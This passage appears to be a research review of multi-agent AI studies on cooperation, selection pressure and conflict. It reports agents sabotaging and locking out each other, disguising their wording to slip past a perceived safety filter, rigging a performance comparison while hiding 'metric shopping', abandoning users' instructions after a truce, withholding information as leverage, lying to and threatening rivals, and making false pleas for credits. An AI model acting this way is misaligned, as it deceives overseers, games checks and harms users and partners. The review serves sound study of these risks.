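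Competition between companies doesn't have to change this. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer, partly because passengers avoid airlines they think are dangerous. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI has more uses than aircraft and that engineers understand it less well, but breeders also worked for centuries without knowing about genes.

A system that understood the selection criteria might hide its selfish aims until after its release. Boudry and Friederich answer that such a system would already have to be selfish, so selection would not explain its selfishness. They acknowledge that this defends their claim about where selfishness comes from but does not make the system less dangerous. They also agree with Hendrycks about systems that "go feral", copying themselves without human supervision and competing for resources. Boudry still takes the evolutionary argument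 more seriously than the better-known argument of instrumental convergence, which holds that self-preservation helps with almost any goal. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* (2026), Boudry calls the instrumental convergence argument weak and speculative.

The comparison with aviation is weaker for cooperation between agents, because the people who choose an agent may not be the ones it harms. Airline passengers are on board if the plane crashes, so their choices favour safety. A firm whose purchasing agent cheats small suppliers keeps the gain, while the suppliers bear the loss. Human selection could then favour agents that cheat, much as some breeders have selected fighting dogs for aggression. Whether it does depends on how profitable cheating is against the other agents in the market, which simulations can test.

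### The Moran process

The Moran process, which Patrick Moran published in 1958, is a simple model of copying in a small population. Every agent plays every other agent and adds up its points. The process then picks one agent to copy, with a chance proportional to its points, and the copy replaces an agent picked at random. These steps repeat until all the agents are of one kind.

In a hypothetical population of three agents, some always defect, the others play Grim, and each pair plays ten rounds on average. As calculated earlier, two Grim players earn 30 points each, and two defectors earn 10 each. When a defector meets a Grim player, the defector earns 14 and the Grim player earns 9.

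| | One defector, two Grim players | Two defectors, one Grim player |
|---|---|---|
| Points for each defector | 14 + 14 = 28 | 14 + 10 = 24 |
| Points for each Grim player | 30 + 9 = 39 | 9 + 9 = 18 |
| Chance of copying a defector | 28/106 = 26% | 48/66 = 73% |
| Chance of gaining a defector | 26% × 2/3 = 18% | 73% × 1/3 = 24% |
| Chance of losing a defector | 74% × 1/3 = 25% | 27% × 2/3 = 18% |

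Otherwise the copy replaces an agent of its own kind, and the number of each kind stays the same. Over all possible sequences of steps, a single defector takes over the population 29 percent of the time, and two defectors do so 70 percent of the time.

These figures are hard to interpret without comparing them with chance. If both kinds of agent always scored the same, each of the three original agents would be equally likely to be the ancestor of the final population. Defectors' chance of takeover would then equal their starting share, which is 33 percent for one defector and 67 percent for two. Defection is therefore at a slight disadvantage when it is rare and a slight advantage when it is common. Most of the 70 percent comes from starting with two defectors out of three.

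### Strategies written by language models

Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, applied this process to strategies written by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They asked each model for 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, then had GPT-4o turn the descriptions into code, which a person can inspect before anyone uses it. Most cooperative and neutral strategies opened by cooperating and then played roughly like tit for tat.

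The researchers also used three kinds of prompt. The first described the game directly, the second had the model criticise and rewrite its first answer, and the third presented the game as a real situation, such as a trade negotiation.

Each population had 12 agents, and each game lasted 1,000 rounds. An agent had a fixed attitude but drew a new strategy with that attitude for every game. Some populations started with four agents of each attitude, and others with eight aggressive agents and two of each of the other attitudes. In the noisy versions, every move had a 10 percent chance of flipping, ten times the rate that Knight and colleagues used in Axelrod's tournament.

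In balanced populations without noise, aggression took over in 4 to 19 percent of runs, depending on the model and prompt, well below its starting share of 33 percent.

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the experiment with GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and ran each setting 500 times instead of 100. The four models and three prompts give twelve combinations. The averages below are calculated from the published results.

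| Starting population | Aggressive share at the start | Runs aggression won, range | Runs aggression won, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced, no noise | 33% | 2–27% | 12.9% |
| Balanced, noise | 33% | 14–40% | 28.8% |
| Aggressive majority, no noise | 67% | 12–65% | 41.8% |
| Aggressive majority, noise | 67% | 52–77% | 64.5% |

In the balanced populations without noise, cooperative agents won most often in ten of the twelve combinations, taking 39 to 70 percent of runs. In four of those ten, their lead over neutral agents was 2 percentage points or less, too small to mean much with 500 runs. Cooperative and neutral agents behaved so similarly that it matters little which of them won. The stronger result is that aggressive agents fell short of their starting share in all twelve combinations.

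With an aggressive majority and noise, aggression won most runs in every combination. But it began with two-thirds of the population, so it would win about 67 percent of runs without any selection. Only three combinations exceeded that, at 70, 73 and 77 percent (the paper's text counts two), and the 70 percent result could be chance. Selection was therefore seldom the reason aggression took over.

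### Why aggression won some populations

In an aggressive population, an agent's success depends mostly on how well it does against aggressive agents. The table shows each kind of agent's average points per round against an aggressive agent, and how often aggressive agents took over when they started as two-thirds of the population and there was no noise. The GPT-4o figures come from the 2025 study.

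| Model and prompt | Aggressive agent's points | Cooperative agent's points | Runs aggression won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, direct | 1.00 | 1.89 | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, self-criticism | 2.43 | 2.77 | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, real situation | 1.29 | 0.99 | 65% |
| GPT-4o, direct | 1.81 | 1.55 | 66% |

With the direct prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6's aggressive agents defected against each other in every round and earned 1 point. Cooperative agents earned much more against them, so a cooperative minority could take over. GPT-4o's aggressive agents earned more against each other than cooperative agents earned against them, like the defectors in the example with Grim.

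Self-criticism made Claude Sonnet 4.6's aggressive strategies much more successful, mainly because they cooperated more. Two of them playing each other earned 2.43 points each, not far below the 3 points for steady cooperation. If aggressive agents took over in that setting, the population's scores would fall much less than with the direct prompt. The attitude labels describe what the researchers requested, and agents with the same label can behave differently. Under the direct prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro's aggressive agents cooperated with each other 41 percent of the time, while GPT-5.4 Mini's did so less than 1 percent of the time.

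Noise helped aggressive agents in every balanced combination. Willis and colleagues suggest that it hides exploitation, because a partner cannot tell a deliberate defection from an accident. Noise also narrows the gaps between scores. With GPT-4o and self-criticism, cooperative agents earned 0.42 points more from each other than aggressive agents earned from them without noise, but only 0.14 more with it. When scores are close, which agents get copied is nearly random, so on average the shares stay near where they started. In Zúñiga Bolívar's results with noise, the average shares were close to the starting shares, at 28.8 percent compared with 33 and 64.5 percent compared with 67.

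Newer models did not consistently do better or worse than older ones. With the direct prompt, an aggressive majority and no noise, aggression won 12 percent of runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 36 percent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With self-criticism, the figures were 59 percent for the newer model and 50 percent for the older one. The studies' methods also differed, because Zúñiga Bolívar had each company's own model write the code. No population in either study mixed models from different companies, and an attitude that died out could not return, so neither study could show the evolutionary cycles described earlier.

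### Anonymous groups of 64

Cooperation did much worse in a larger simulation by the same King's College London team. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) modelled 512 users who each choose an AI model and tell it to be "Collective" or "Selfish". The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini, and they again wrote their strategies in advance.

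The agents played three games in groups of 4 or 64: a public goods game, a collective-risk game and a game with a shared resource that regrows. In each generation, every user compared results with one other user, chosen at random, and was more likely to copy that user's model and instruction if the other user had earned more. Users also occasionally switched at random. The researchers ran each version 100 times, for 2,000 generations each time. In the table, welfare is the group's total reward on a scale from the lowest possible (0 percent) to the highest (100 percent).

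| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

Without selection, random switching would keep the Collective share at 50 percent on average. Selection pushed it far below that in all three games with groups of 64, and slightly above it in only one game with groups of 4.

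A cooperating agent gives up more in a large group. In the public goods game, which doubles contributions and splits them equally, a contributor gets back half of its contribution in a group of 4, but only 3 percent in a group of 64. Willis and colleagues point to another reason larger groups are riskier. If half the users are Collective, about 1 in 16 groups of 4 will consist entirely of Collective agents by chance, and their success will attract imitators. For a group of 64, the chance is 1 in 18 quintillion. The results depended on how strongly users favoured higher earners, but larger groups remained riskier.

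Zúñiga Bolívar describes this study as having found that newer models make outcomes worse, and leaves open why that conflicts with the cooperative results from 12 agents. But the version that Willis and colleagues presented at a workshop in May 2026 tests three current models and no older ones, so it cannot show an effect of newness. The experiments do differ in several other ways:

| | Populations of 12 | Population of 512 |
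|---|---|---|
| Players in a game | 2 | 4 or 64 |
| What each agent observes | Its partner's moves | How many others cooperated |
| Rounds per game | 1,000 | 20 |
| Models in one population | One | Three |
| Can a lost attitude return? | No | Yes |

Population size is probably not the main cause, because the groups of 4 and of 64 came from the same 512 users. Retaliation is a more likely explanation. It works between two agents, but in an anonymous group of 64, as in Cleanup with five players, an agent that stops cooperating also punishes those that cooperated.

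Both kinds of experiment included GPT-5.4 Mini. In pairs, its aggressive strategies won only 2 percent of balanced runs with the direct prompt and no noise. In groups of 64, users with its Selfish strategies made up 65 percent of the population in the public goods game and 80 percent in the collective-risk game. The model's age cannot explain this difference, since both results come from the same model.

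A purchasing agent that deals with known partners is closer to the first kind of experiment, while agents that draw on a common service without identifying one another are closer to the second. As a real example of the second, Willis and colleagues cite programs gathering training data for AI models, which have overloaded small code-hosting websites and knocked some offline.

### When a market pays only for brevity

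In all these simulations, the researchers chose the attitudes, and selection changed only how common each one was. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) let the instructions themselves evolve. Their experiment measured accuracy rather than cooperation, but it shows what can happen to a useful trait that nobody pays for.

Each population had 20 agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differing only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before each task. In each of 25 rounds, every agent had to solve the same problem, such as (60,494 × 65,125) − (15,306 × 43,936). Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and received 100 for any answer, right or wrong. One market fined agents 500 for each wrong answer, while the other charged them 1 unit for each token (a word or part of a word) they wrote.

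The researchers replaced each bankrupt agent by picking one of the five most profitable survivors and having Claude rewrite its prompt "with variation". Neither the agents nor the model rewriting the prompts knew the market's payoff rules. The agents also had no memory and got no feedback, so they could not have worked out a strategy for the market.

A third version had no payments. In each round, two randomly chosen agents left, and rewritten copies of other randomly chosen agents replaced them. This control shows the effect of rewriting without selection. Vallinder and Hughes could not separate the two effects in their experiment with advice passed between generations. The table gives averages over ten runs of each version.

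| Market | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round |
|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| No selection | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

Both markets put similar pressure on the first agents. With fines, an agent broke even if it was right 80 percent of the time, and one that was right 37 percent of the time lost about 215 units a round. With charges, an agent broke even if it wrote 100 tokens, and one that wrote 309 lost 209 units.

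Accuracy collapsed in the market that charged for tokens but never penalised mistakes. The model multiplied more accurately when it wrote out its working, so selection for short answers also removed correct ones. In eight of the ten runs, every surviving prompt in this market descended from a single original. One late prompt began "You are a silent calculator". In the market with fines, late prompts included instructions for agents to double-check their work.

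Accuracy also rose by 29 points without selection. With only ten runs, that rise could be chance, but rewriting may tend to produce more careful prompts. If so, rewriting accounts for part of the improvement in the market with fines, and selection for brevity outweighed its effect in the market that charged for tokens. Accuracy in that market ended 57 points below the control, a statistically significant difference.

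This result qualifies Boudry and Friederich's reply. The person who designed the market surely did not want wrong answers, but selection acted only on what the market charged for. A real customer would probably notice that nine answers in ten were wrong, but a firm could find it harder to notice harm to its trading partners.

Whether cooperation would erode in the same way depends on what it correlates with. If a model has to think more to treat partners fairly, charging for tokens could weaken cooperation. But written reasoning lowered cooperation in many of the 500-round games, so shorter answers might make some models more cooperative.

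### Copying a choice that paid off

Agents can also imitate one another without anyone replacing them. In *Alignment Tipping Process* (2026, first released in 2025), Han, Xiong and colleagues tested whether agents would abandon a trained preference after seeing others benefit from doing so.

Eight agents played three rounds. In each round they chose at the same time whether to "collude", then saw everyone's choices and the results. If enough of them colluded, their money grew by 20 percent. If too few did, the colluders lost 20 percent and the others kept what they had. The number of colluders required was 2, 4, 6 or 8.

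The agents ran on Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Han and colleagues compared the original model with two versions they had trained to refuse collusion, one using pairs of preferred and rejected answers (DPO) and the other using reinforcement learning (GRPO). When success required four colluders, the original model colluded 76.8 percent of the time. DPO lowered this to 57.1 percent and GRPO to 35.7 percent.

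The effect of training weakened when collusion was easy. When success required two or four colluders, early successes drew in more agents, and collusion rose over the three rounds. In one run with the GRPO version, five agents colluded in the first round, seven in the second and all eight in the third. Some that were cautious at first cited the first round's result as a reason to join. When success required six or eight colluders, early failures discouraged the agents, and collusion often fell almost to zero.

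Han and colleagues describe this as alignment giving way to self-interest, but the choice was milder than the word "collusion" suggests. In their sample prompt, colluding means investing in a shared pool. If enough agents invest, everyone's money grows, including that of agents that did not invest. The prompt contains no rule against investing, and no outsider loses by it. In this report's terms, investing is cooperation, which grew after success and eroded after failure. The alignment that gave way was a trained preference against investing. The experiment is better evidence that agents copy a choice they see succeed than that they will break a rule they know about.

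The effects of training lasted better in a second experiment, where eight agents bargained for six rounds over a number such as a city's noise limit. Some were supposed to raise the number and others to lower it. A version of Qwen3-4B trained to keep to its role rarely strayed from it in any round, while the untrained version and GPT-4.1-mini strayed more often as the rounds passed.

### Changed weights and changed context

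In both of Han and colleagues' group experiments, the agents adapted during the rounds only through in-context learning, so deleting the history from their prompts would return them to their first-round behaviour.

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested how changes to an agent's context and weights affect its safety, rather than its cooperation. In one experiment, an agent running on Qwen3-Coder-480B summarised lessons from ordinary software tasks and kept them in its memory. The share of requests for harmful code that it refused fell from 99.4 percent without the lessons to 54.4 percent with them, although its weights had not changed.

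In other experiments, models trained themselves on tasks they had generated, and every model tested became less safe. When the researchers tracked two models over 200 training steps, safety declined gradually. Restoring an earlier version of the model would reverse such a decline, but clearing an agent's memory would not.

A firm that copies a successful competitor by switching to the same model gets everything that training put into the weights. It gets what the competitor's agent learned on the job only if it also copies the agent's memory.

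## Agents with conflicting instructions on one machine

If many firms copy the same successful competitor, their agents may all run on one model. The agents can still work against each other, because each follows its own firm's instructions. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that when copies of a model received instructions they could not all carry out, they consistently began by sabotaging one another. Whether they later made peace depended heavily on the model.

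### Three copies and one program

Anthropic gave three copies of a Claude model a computer each, and access to a fourth computer that held a Python program. Each copy had four hours to convert the program into a different language, such as Rust, Go or TypeScript. None knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times with each model. Anthropic had seen similar behaviour in real use.

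Whichever model they ran on, the agents soon assumed that someone was obstructing them on purpose. They shut down one another's programs, blocked one another's access to the machine and disguised their own work so that the others would leave it alone. Some of the sabotage ran automatically while the agents did other things.

Forgiveness can end a cycle of retaliation between tit-for-tat players, but it would not have been enough here, because an agent that resumed its task would again undo the others' work. The agents had to find out why they kept clashing and then agree on what to do about it.

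### How the conflicts ended

Anthropic counted a run as settled by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all three agreed on a resolution. Mythos 5, the most capable model in the experiment, reached a truce in 98 percent of its runs. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Most runs with Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models settled within two hours.

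In some runs with Mythos 5 and its predecessor, Mythos Preview, one agent won by force, then reversed the lockout and agreed to a truce, so a run that ended in a truce was not necessarily peaceful throughout. An agent that cared only about its own task would have had little reason to give up that advantage, unless it expected a person to object.

The agents that made peace began by recognising that the others were following conflicting instructions and were not acting out of malice. Many then apologised in notes left with the shared code, removed their sabotage and explained the conflict. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote that its peers had "behaved with integrity" and that it had "behaved badly". Removing the sabotage probably made the apologies more believable, since an agent that planned to resume the fight would want to keep its defences. The agents also asked for a person to step in. That was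 the only way to find out which language the program's owners wanted.

Anthropic suspects that Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 kept escalating because they failed to consider what the other agents were trying to do. The outcomes fit that explanation, but the experiment did not test it separately. A direct test would be to tell the older models about the conflicting instructions at the start and check whether they still fight.

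Cooperation thus grew within a run because the agents learned about one another. The models' weights did not change, so three new copies would probably start with the same suspicions unless they could read the earlier notes.

### When a truce abandons the user

In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents settled the conflict by building the program in each language, comparing the versions' performance and letting the winner take over. Such a contest makes sense for copies of one model. If three equally able agents fight until one wins, each has a one-in-three chance of finishing its task, and the fight may leave the program unusable. A fair contest gives each agent the same chance without that risk.

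However, the contest may not have been fair. One Rust agent expected its language to win and looked for performance measures that would favour Rust but still seem neutral to the others. In its private reasoning, it warned itself not to be seen as "metric shopping". The Go and TypeScript agents accepted the result and abandoned their users' instructions.

Only an agreement among the agents held the losers to that result, so a purely self-interested agent could have resumed the fight. The losers may have accepted the result because they were disposed to keep agreements, or because they cared too little about their instructions. Either way, two of the three users did not get what they had asked for. The 98 percent figure therefore measures peace among the agents, not how well they served their users.

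*Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, Cooperative AI Foundation, 2026) describes the trade-off. Agents that readily drop their own task for one assigned by a group are easier to draw into large-scale collusion. Agents that cling to their own task may take extreme action to finish it or resist correction by people. Asking a person avoids both problems, but it takes time and reduces the independence that firms use agents for.

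Mythos 5 agents have also fought when their instructions did not conflict. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports one case from the company's own use, in which a setup fault sometimes put several agents solving mathematics problems in the same workspace, with shared files and tools. Many shut down the others' programs and tried to protect their own. Some wrongly believed that a safety filter was stopping their work because of words in their reasoning, so they disguised their vocabulary. Anthropic describes no truce in this case, the only one its monitoring found. The agents had no opposing goals to negotiate over, and those that blamed a filter had no reason to contact anyone. A high truce rate in one experiment may therefore be a poor guide to conflicts whose cause the agents misread.

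### Trusting the right source

Agents start needless fights when they assume malice too quickly, and they are easy to deceive when they trust everyone. Anthropic tested for both problems.

In the first test, a model made ten to fifteen decisions, such as which of two routes to take, about a world it could not see. It relied on four scripted scouts, each of which reported part of the truth. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and the model received no warning that any scout might be unreliable. Because the scouts' reports overlapped, the model could compare them to find the liar. When two scouts disagree about the speed of a route, either could be wrong, but if the other two also contradict one of them, that scout is the likely liar and the model can ignore its later reports.

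Newer models generally made better use of these contradictions. As the scout lied more often, the Sonnet models' accuracy in choosing routes fell to 62 percent, while Mythos 5's stayed near 85 percent.

The second test rewarded listening to a minority. Groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts known to all four favoured the wrong option, while each fact favouring the right one was known to only one member. The group could succeed only if members shared what they alone knew and the others took it seriously. Each model played 400 rounds.

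Groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85 percent of the time. Groups running the other models did so only 17 to 36 percent of the time, below the 50 percent expected from chance. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time, so the groups failed at sharing and weighing information rather than at reasoning from it. Groups of people often fail in the same way, because they mostly discuss what everyone already knows.

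Being more sceptical of everyone would help in the first test but hurt in the second, where the lone informed member contradicts an apparent consensus. Mythos 5 did well in both, so it was not simply more suspicious than the other models. Well-placed trust depends on the source and on what others can confirm. Anthropic points out that people have institutions that help with this. Courts discount testimony from witnesses with something to gain but protect a lone witness, and the risk of a bad reputation discourages lying. Agents usually have no reputation at stake and no court to appeal to when they meet.

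### Copies that err together

Checking one source against another works best when the sources make different mistakes. If five agents each have a 10 percent chance of misjudging a situation and their errors are independent, all five will be wrong together once in 100,000 cases, compared with once in ten if they always judge alike. In the shared fishery, one agent that worked out the sustainable catch could correct the other four, but this is less likely if the agents tend to make the same miscalculations.

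Anthropic found many signs that copies of a model think alike. When 30 agents started work on a game at the same time, 18 gave their separate versions of the code the same name. In several writing workshops, more than one agent chose the title "The Cartographer's Last Commission", although nobody had suggested a subject. When Anthropic asked a group of agents to each build something impressive, over half picked one of two kinds of program. Although the agents could talk to each other, those with similar projects ran into similar failures.

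In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with communication, copies of an AI agent settled on the same strategy and all defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards. In another experiment, agents shared a system that could process only a limited number of jobs. With no other way to coordinate, they flooded it with automatic requests, which would have been a sensible way for one agent to get ahead if no others had done the same. In one run, the system accepted only 117 of 2.4 million requests.

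Similar agents can also agree more easily. An agent that proposes a truce to its own copies is offering something it would probably accept itself, and copies quickly agreed on prices in another of Anthropic's experiments. Mythos 5's high truce rate might therefore be lower in a mixed population, which the experiment did not include. Agents in real use will vary more because they run on different models and have different histories.

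Anderson sees correlated behaviour as a reason to worry about agents that misbehave only in particular situations. If one copy disobeys its instructions in some situation, other copies in the same situation are likely to do the same. A monitor running on the same model might fail along with them, so Anderson recommends using a different model, ideally from a different family.

### Withholding help that costs nothing

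The agents in the language-conversion experiment could not all succeed. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* removed that obstacle by letting agents help each other at no loss to themselves and telling every agent to maximise the group's total revenue. Gemini 2.5 Pro did well in this setting, but other models did not.

Ten copies of a model played for 20 rounds. Together they held 100 pieces of information, and each agent always had two tasks, each requiring four pieces. A public directory listed who held what. Agents could request, send and submit as much as they liked at no cost, and a sender kept a copy of anything it sent. Only the agent that submitted a task earned the $10,000 for it, so sending information did not change the sender's revenue.

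The best plan was to request every missing piece, send whatever others requested and submit each task once it was complete. An agent that requests pieces in one round can submit the task in the next, so ten agents with two tasks each can finish about 10 × 2 × 20/2 = 200 tasks in 20 rounds. A simple program that followed this plan averaged 204.

The researchers then automated one half of the exchange at a time. In one version, the system sent every useful request, and the agents only had to answer and submit. In the other, it answered every request truthfully, and the agents only had to ask and submit. The table gives completed tasks as a share of the program's score for six of the eight models tested:

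| Model | Ordinary game | System sends requests | System answers requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30% | 86% | 26% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash shared willingly but was poor at asking. OpenAI's o3 did nearly perfect work when it was sure to get answers, but got very little done when its copies had to provide them. The researchers attribute the low scores of o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini to withholding.

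The evidence is strongest for o3. It wrote about withholding information or using it as leverage in 39 percent of its private notes, and in one it called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". Notes by Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 never contained such language. Some o3 agents planned to wait for replies before sending anything. When every agent is a copy with the same plan, each waits for the others and little gets sent. The notes match what the agents did, though a model's notes may justify a choice rather than cause it.

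The evidence that o3-mini deliberately withheld information is weaker. Its score fell from 50 to 17 percent when the system took over the requests, which unwillingness to share would not explain alone. The number of automatic requests may have confused it. Only 0.1 percent of its notes mentioned withholding or leverage. It submitted only 61 percent of the tasks for which it had every piece, so part of its shortfall came from failing to finish work.

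The researchers tried three remedies. They spelled out the best plan in the instructions, paid senders $1,000 for each piece they shared, or hid the other agents' earnings along with system messages and the agent's own past notes. The table gives the change in completed tasks:

| Model | Plan spelled out | Bonus for sharing | Limited information |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | +82.6% | +190.7% | +22.1% |
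| GPT-5-mini | +99.3% | +74.5% | +48.8% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | +64.4% | +20.3% | +113.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +2.4% | +1.1% | +0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +5.9% | −4.7% | −15.0% |

The bonus nearly tripled o3's output, but o3 still achieved only about half as much as the program. The researchers conclude that clear instructions help models that lack skill, while small payments help those that are unwilling. GPT-5-mini fits this division poorly, because the researchers had classed it as unwilling, yet the instructions helped it more than the bonus did. It may have withheld information partly because it did not treat sharing as part of its task.

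The bonus and the instructions lead to different kinds of cooperation. An agent that shares for a bonus may stop when the bonus ends, whereas the instructions did not change the incentives. The study did not remove either one partway through a game, so it did not test which effect would last.

The effect of longer games varied by model. When games ran for 30 rounds instead of 10, o3's output rose from 15 to 25 percent of the program's score, while GPT-5-mini's fell from 66 to 39 percent and Claude Sonnet 4's from 66 to 61 percent. With 20 agents instead of 10, the program's score nearly doubled, but DeepSeek-R1 groups completed no more tasks.

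### Whether capability brings cooperation

Across the eight models, cooperation had almost no correlation (0.16) with general ability, as measured by people's ratings of the models' answers. Eight models are too few to rule out a fairly strong relation in either direction, so capability may still matter. But a more capable model can cooperate less, as o3 did compared with o3-mini.

Anthropic's tests give more support to the idea that capability helps agents cooperate. Mythos 5 made the best use of conflicting reports, listened when only one member of a group had the relevant information, and nearly always reached a truce. Each of these requires an agent to work out what others know or want, which a more capable model should do better. But the same ability helps an agent win by force, and the Mythos models often locked the other agents out before agreeing to a truce. Anthropic also trained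 its newer models differently from its older ones, so comparing them cannot separate the effect of capability from that of training.

Some apparent progress in cooperation came from agents avoiding one another. Anthropic had teams of up to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a fantasy game. Agents running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 worked on the same files, but their changes often conflicted and few reached the finished program. Agents running Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted, mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only agents running Sonnet 5, the newest of the five models tested, both shared files and got most of their changes accepted, though every team's game was bad.

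Training can make a capable model hostile. Anderson recounts that Claude began to lie to and threaten rivals in a business simulation after Anthropic trained it to do business tasks and resist hostile agents. When Anthropic left this training out of Opus 4.8, the behaviour disappeared and the model was no less capable, which suggests that the training had caused the hostility. The improvement did not carry over to every later model. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 set a record in a vending-machine simulation while breaking truces and ignoring refunds, so a firm that chose its agent by profit alone would have picked it.

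## Simulated towns that ran for fifteen days

The agents that fought over one program had a fixed task and four hours to finish it. In May 2026 Emergence AI, a startup that sells AI software to businesses, published a longer and less structured experiment, in which groups of ten agents lived in simulated towns for fifteen days. The company's report, *EMERGENCE WORLD*, gives the main results, and Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) describe the methods in *Emergence World*. Four of the towns each ran on a different model, and the fifth mixed all four.

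### Ten agents and no police

All five towns had the same map, starting conditions and ten roles, such as explorer, engineer and conflict mediator. The agents had more than 120 tools, from sending messages to setting fire to buildings, and kept lasting memories of events and relationships. The agents' energy ran down constantly, and an agent that ran out died. Recharging cost credits. Each agent started with three credits and could earn more by presenting its achievements to the others, who voted on who deserved a grant. Agents could also give each other credits or steal them.

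Any agent could propose a law, which passed if 70 percent of the agents voted for it. They could also vote to remove an agent permanently. The rules banned theft, violence, arson, deception and hoarding, but nobody enforced them. Agents could report crimes at a police station. In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) rebuilt the town from the published prompts and logs and found that these reports had no effect.

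| Town | Recorded crimes | Agents alive at the end | Articles added to the constitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 | 32 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 | 12 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0 (all died within four days) | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 (all died within seven days) | 0 |
| Mixed | 352 | 3 | 15 |

The towns differed from the first day. In the Grok town, one agent punched another within hours, the victim hit back at once, and five agents had committed crimes by nightfall. Cooperation never formed there, so the town is not an example of cooperation eroding over time. The Claude agents passed twelve measures on their first day, including a tax on inactivity. Over the whole run they cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98 percent of them in favour, which Emergence AI describes as rubber-stamping. The GPT-5-mini agents never voted and died because they neglected to keep themselves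 powered.

Order eroded in the Gemini town, where crimes were still rising when the experiment ended. Akkil and colleagues also ran an automated classifier over every action, and it flagged about 36 violations a day in the first week and 77 a day after that. These totals are too high because the classifier counted attempts and mentions of crimes as well as completed ones, but they show the trend.

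In the mixed town, crimes levelled off at 352 when seven agents died. The survivors may have shown more restraint, but there were also fewer agents left to commit crimes or suffer them.

According to Hyland-Wood and colleagues, the deaths in the Grok town's original logs appear to come from lack of energy rather than violence, and some agents died while holding credits that would have paid for a recharge.

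### What counted as a crime

Akkil and colleagues define a crime as a successful punch, theft or arson. Deception was also against the rules, but it happens in ordinary speech, so they looked for it separately and checked suspicious claims against the record of credits. The Claude town had the most confirmed cases, with 18 false pleas in which an agent told a neighbour that it had no credits and was about to shut down when it still had some. The mixed town had 7 such pleas, the Grok town 4 and the Gemini town 3.

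A false plea exploits a neighbour's willingness to help, so it is a clearer case of defection than a punch. False pleas appeared late in the Claude town, where the classifier flagged nothing in the first nine days and 29 actions afterwards. Eleven of these were part of experiments in which agents spread false claims to see how others would react, and the other 18 were the false pleas. The 29 actions came from only about six episodes, because a plea sent to five neighbours counts five times. Still, agents in this town became less honest over time while its crime count stayed at zero. Angelo (2026), in *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society*, called Claude the safest of the models based on that count.

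Giving was not higher in the towns with less crime. Agents in the mixed town transferred 4.44 credits per agent per day to one another, compared with 1.40 in the Gemini town and 0.81 in the Claude town. Some of these transfers may have been payments rather than gifts.

The crime totals are uncertain. Emergence AI reports 352 crimes in the mixed town, but the breakdown by agent in Akkil and colleagues adds up to 237, and neither publication explains the difference. Akkil and colleagues also count at least one act of intimidation, which their definition of crime leaves out.

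The agents' instructions encouraged some of the crime. Every agent's prompt listed punching and intimidating others as ways to gain influence, then added that physical violence was criminal. Anchor, the conflict mediator, was told to create "real stakes" through means including "physical confrontations". The intelligence specialist's role included the advice "Take what you can". An agent could therefore commit crimes just by following its role. Hyland-Wood and colleagues found that influence had no effect in the original town, so agents gained nothing by punching others. Totals that include such crimes are a poor measure of how agents respond to temptation.

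### Claude agents in mixed company

Emergence AI reports that Claude agents, which were peaceful among themselves, "adopted coercive tactics like intimidation and theft" in the mixed town. The company suggests that a safe agent can learn unsafe norms from its peers, which it calls "normative drift". Desmarais reported the idea for a wider public in *AI agents turned to theft, intimidation and collapse in simulated worlds*. If the company's suggestion is right, a purchasing agent's good record with one set of partners would be a poor guide to how it will treat another.

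The evidence for this is three actions by one agent. The mixed town had two Claude agents, Lovely and Kade. Lovely committed no crimes, and Kade committed three in 4,122 actions. A Gemini agent called Flora had been burning down buildings for days, including Kade's home and the library twice each. On the tenth day, Kade threatened Flora once and stole from it twice.

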